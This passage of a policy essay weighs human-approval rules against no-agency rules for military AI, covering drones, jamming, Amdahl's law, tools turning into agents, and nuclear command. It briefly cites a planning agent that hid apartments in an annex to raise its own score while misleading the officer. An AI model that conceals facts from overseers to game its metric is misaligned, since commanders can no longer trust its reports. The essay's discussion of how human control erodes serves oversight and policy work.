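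The ban on directing other systems is the most promising clause because, like an approval rule, it covers a specific event, such as a program sending a message that makes a drone turn round. Administrators can block such messages and inspectors can read the logs. Drafters would still have to exempt a radar that steers its own beam towards a faint echo, and decide whether fetching a file from a database counts. A program can also direct a drone without sending it a message, if the crew always flies where the screen suggests. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes a similar effect on the roads, where so many drivers follow navigation apps that the apps change the traffic without controlling any cars.

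| Clause | Ordinary software it would also ban | Planner it would let through |
|---|---|---|
| No planning beyond a set horizon | Scheduler for refuelling flights | Agent that picks one step at a time by its estimated chance of final success |
| No sub-goals of its own | Missile that computes an interception point | Agent that combines approved actions in a new order |
| No directing other systems | Radar that steers its own beam | Agent whose suggestions a drone crew always follows |

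Regulators might do better to test behaviour. They could give the software a goal in a simulation, take away a refuelling aircraft or close a road, and see whether it finds another way to the goal without instructions. A planning agent would rebuild its timetable, while a classifier would keep producing the same labels. Regulators wouldn't need a theory of what goes on inside the model, but someone would have to choose the obstacles and the pass mark, and repeat the test whenever the software was updated or connected to something new.

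A no-agency rule is therefore much harder to word than an approval rule. The most effective clause restricts what the software can access, but an administrator can change that restriction as quickly as a commander can waive an approval.

### Approval as a setting

Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but crews have used it with an operator making the final decision. In such a weapon, human approval depends on the configuration and the standing orders, and whoever writes the orders can remove it without building anything. Just Security gives other examples of weapons used with less autonomy than they have. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a munition from the American company AeroVironment, could pursue a chosen target after losing their data link, though operators largely flew them until the final dive.

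Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a crew approved a strike by such a weapon. STM, the Turkish maker of the Kargu-2 drone, says a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes. In 2021 a UN report described the drone being used in Libya to find convoys and retreating fighters and attack them with no data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously, which STM disputes. The damage from a strike doesn't show whether anyone approved it, and the army that fired holds the logs that would, so an inspector can verify an approval rule only with that army's cooperation.

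Jamming gives commanders a defensible reason to change the setting. Most drones depend on a radio link to fly, navigate and fire, and CSIS notes that electronic warfare, terrain, distance or the curve of the earth can cut it. In Ukraine's Spiderweb raid, once operators had chosen the target groups, the drones could continue even if they lost their signal.

Suppose an army sends 100 drones against an airfield and jamming cuts the link to 70 of them before the final approach. If a person must approve each target at that point, only 30 can attack. If the other 70 may choose their own targets, and choose correctly 80 per cent of the time, 56 more hit the right target and 14 hit something else. Strict approval therefore prevents 14 wrong strikes but also 56 correct ones. Few commanders would accept that loss at an airfield full of bombers, but they should accept it on a road that refugees are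 using.

A well-drafted rule would specify what a drone does when it loses contact with its operator. The drone could turn back, or continue only against the particular object the operator has already approved. The second option keeps most of the value of approval if the drone is good at recognising that object. It also gives commanders a lawful way to respond to jamming, so they have less reason to abandon the rule.

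Staffing is the other pressure. According to CSIS, a typical strike by a single small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, among them a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to engage. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. An army short of soldiers will want one person to look after many drones, and at some number that person will only be watching for disasters instead of approving attacks.

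### The slowest step

Branwen uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to explain how keeping a person in a fast process limits its speed. The law says that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the parts left unchanged. If software takes 30 minutes to find a target and plan the strike, and an officer takes ten minutes to check it, faster software can't bring the total below ten minutes.

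| | Software | Officer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 min | 10 min | 40 min |
| Software 10 times faster | 3 min | 10 min | 13 min |
| Software 100 times faster | 18 s | 10 min | 10 min 18 s |
| The same, with a 20-second check | 18 s | 20 s | 38 s |

As long as the officer keeps the ten-minute check, better software can never make the headquarters more than four times as fast as it was at the start. In the third row, the officer accounts for 97 per cent of the time. Improving the software again would save a few seconds, while cutting the check to 20 seconds would save almost ten minutes. Every effort to make the process faster therefore puts pressure on the officer's check, even if nobody is careless.

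The argument applies only where speed matters. A missile launcher may drive off within minutes, but a building that has stood in the same place for a decade will still be there tomorrow, and an army would lose almost nothing by spending ten minutes reviewing its file. Armies that review every target as quickly as they review moving ones would give up the check where it is easiest to keep. A rule could guard against this by setting a minimum review time for fixed sites, which would be as easy to verify as the approval itself.

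### Why tools turn into agents

Branwen also argues that a no-agency rule would be unstable, for two reasons. People usually want something done, so a system that acts is worth more to them than one that only gives advice. Agency also makes software better even at answering questions, because an agent can choose which data to look at and how long to think.

A drone search illustrates the second reason. Suppose there are 100 suspicious objects, and one pass gives a clear answer for 80 of them. A fixed plan that looks twice at everything needs 200 passes. Software that goes back only to the 20 unclear objects needs 120, and loses very little by skipping a second look at the rest. It needs fewer passes because it decides where to look next, which a no-agency rule would forbid.

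Branwen adds a short proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing but answer questions, which makes it a tool, so the best agent should never do worse than the best tool and will do better whenever acting helps. Branwen notes that the proof assumes the agent has had enough experience to learn when not to act. That assumption is shaky in war, where there are few chances to practise and bad experiments kill people. The proof also measures performance by the agent's own score. The planner that hid the apartments in an annex scored 72, against 54 for the honest plan, but it left the officer worse off.

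Branwen uses "advanced" chess, in which human players work with programs, as a case where the human contribution shrank. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later they mainly picked among moves that the software suggested. From about 2007, wins increasingly came from mistakes by the human half of the opposing team, including clicks on the wrong square. This ought to worry people who rely on human approval, but chess differs from targeting. It has fixed rules, full information and an undisputed winner, and a program can be tested over a million games, while nobody can use repeated trials to find out whether a truck beside a school was a launcher.

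Branwen allows that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of correlated failures, such as a hacked drone fleet, may slow the move to agents, but still predicts that the Pentagon will slide towards fully autonomous drone warfare. The record so far is mixed. American policy had people choosing every target in Iran, but the Pentagon is setting up a headquarters for autonomous warfare.

Agency is also easy to add. A short script turned the launcher classifier into an agent without retraining the model. Language models take even less work to turn into agents. Branwen had thought the danger of planning inside a supposed tool was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, proved good at imitating agents. An army could buy a model that shows no agency in any test and be running an agent a month later, without the supplier changing any code.

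Neither limit holds by itself. Commanders can waive human approval when the communications link fails or approval requests pile up, and programmers can give the system agency whenever that improves results.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments have come closest to a shared approval rule on nuclear weapons, where mistakes would do the most harm. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. Their statement was political and did not provide for inspections or define control.

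The decision comes late in a long process. Satellites pick up the heat of a missile launch, and radars look for the missiles. Analysts judge whether the signals amount to an attack, advisers set out possible responses, a leader chooses, and orders go to the crews. The statement covers the leader's choice but places no limit on software in warning, analysis or advice, so a state could replace an officer like Petrov with a program and still keep its word.

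A leader can keep the final decision but lose most of the judgment in it. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm once a year, and a real attack would come once in a thousand years. About one alarm in 1,001 is then real. If a program reports 95 per cent confidence because the heat signature closely matches that of a missile, the figure doesn't account for how rare attacks are. A leader with ten minutes to decide has no practical way to discover this, so the program will probably determine the decision.

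A no-agency rule would catch other things and miss the worst one.

| Function | Approval rule on the Lima model | No-agency rule |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | No limit | Fixed detection allowed; no software that re-aims satellites to pursue its own hypothesis |
| Analysis | No limit | Scoring allowed; no agent that decides what to check and when to stop |
| Advice | No limit | Ready-made options allowed; no agent that devises a war plan |
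| Decision | A leader must decide | A fixed trigger could decide |
| Sending orders and launching | Limited only in that a leader must have decided | A fixed program could do it |

The gap in the right-hand column is alarming because a circuit that launched every missile when sensors registered three nuclear explosions would satisfy a no-agency rule. Like the Harpy, but on a much larger scale, it would act without plans, sub-goals or initiative. Nobody should rely on that rule alone for a weapon that can destroy a country. Requiring only human approval is much less dangerous, but it leaves an agent free to influence what a frightened leader believes.

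The United States used stronger wording in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, where it promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers warning and analysis, and "executing" covers the launch, so the promise requires a person at more than one point. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment that year. The American wording still does not exclude agents, since an analyst who approved an agent's assessment would be a human in the loop, and "critical" leaves room for argument.

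The broader wording has also been harder to get other states to adopt. The United States included it in the political declaration on military AI that it published in February 2023 and invited other states to join. The version released that November, endorsed by dozens of states, omitted the nuclear clause. The Lima statement, which China accepted, uses the narrower wording.

Human approval is probably more durable for nuclear weapons than for drones, because it depends on more than a setting. Many American nuclear weapons have locks that prevent anyone from arming them without the right code, and crews work under rules that require two people to act together. There are few of these weapons, and leaders have strong reasons not to share the decision. A ministry that wanted to protect approval for ordinary weapons could copy the lock, for instance by building munitions that cannot arm without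 a new code from an approving officer. But these munitions would be useless when jamming blocked the code, so an army would adopt the lock only for weapons it could do without.

### The two rules on the four cases

Together, the two rules would allow only the classifier that lists targets for a person to approve. They would forbid a ship's automatic missile defences unless the drafters wrote an exception, but they would permit a scoring program like Lavender with an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name. Separate rules would have to set how much time and evidence the officer gets.

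The main advantage of having both limits is that an army would have to break two rules to get a system that plans and fires on its own. Removing only the approval step would turn the classifier into something like a Harpy, and adding only a planner would turn it into an agent that still needs human approval. If each rule had a one in five chance of lapsing during a war, and the lapses were unrelated, both would lapse in one war out of 25. The real figure would be higher, because the need for speed weakens both rules. A commander who can't wait for an officer's approval is also likely to want software that decides where to look next.

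| | Approval rule | No-agency rule | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier that lists targets for sign-off** | Permitted | Permitted, until someone adds a script that acts on its output | Permitted |
| **Language-model agent that plans strikes for sign-off** | Permitted, however much it plans | Banned, if inspectors can agree that it plans | Banned, on the same condition |
| **Radar-homing munition such as the Harpy** | Banned, unless a person approves each radar | Permitted | Banned, unless a person approves each radar |
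| **System that plans and fires, such as Fury** | Banned, until someone adds a confirmation step | Banned, even with a confirmation step | Banned, even with a confirmation step |
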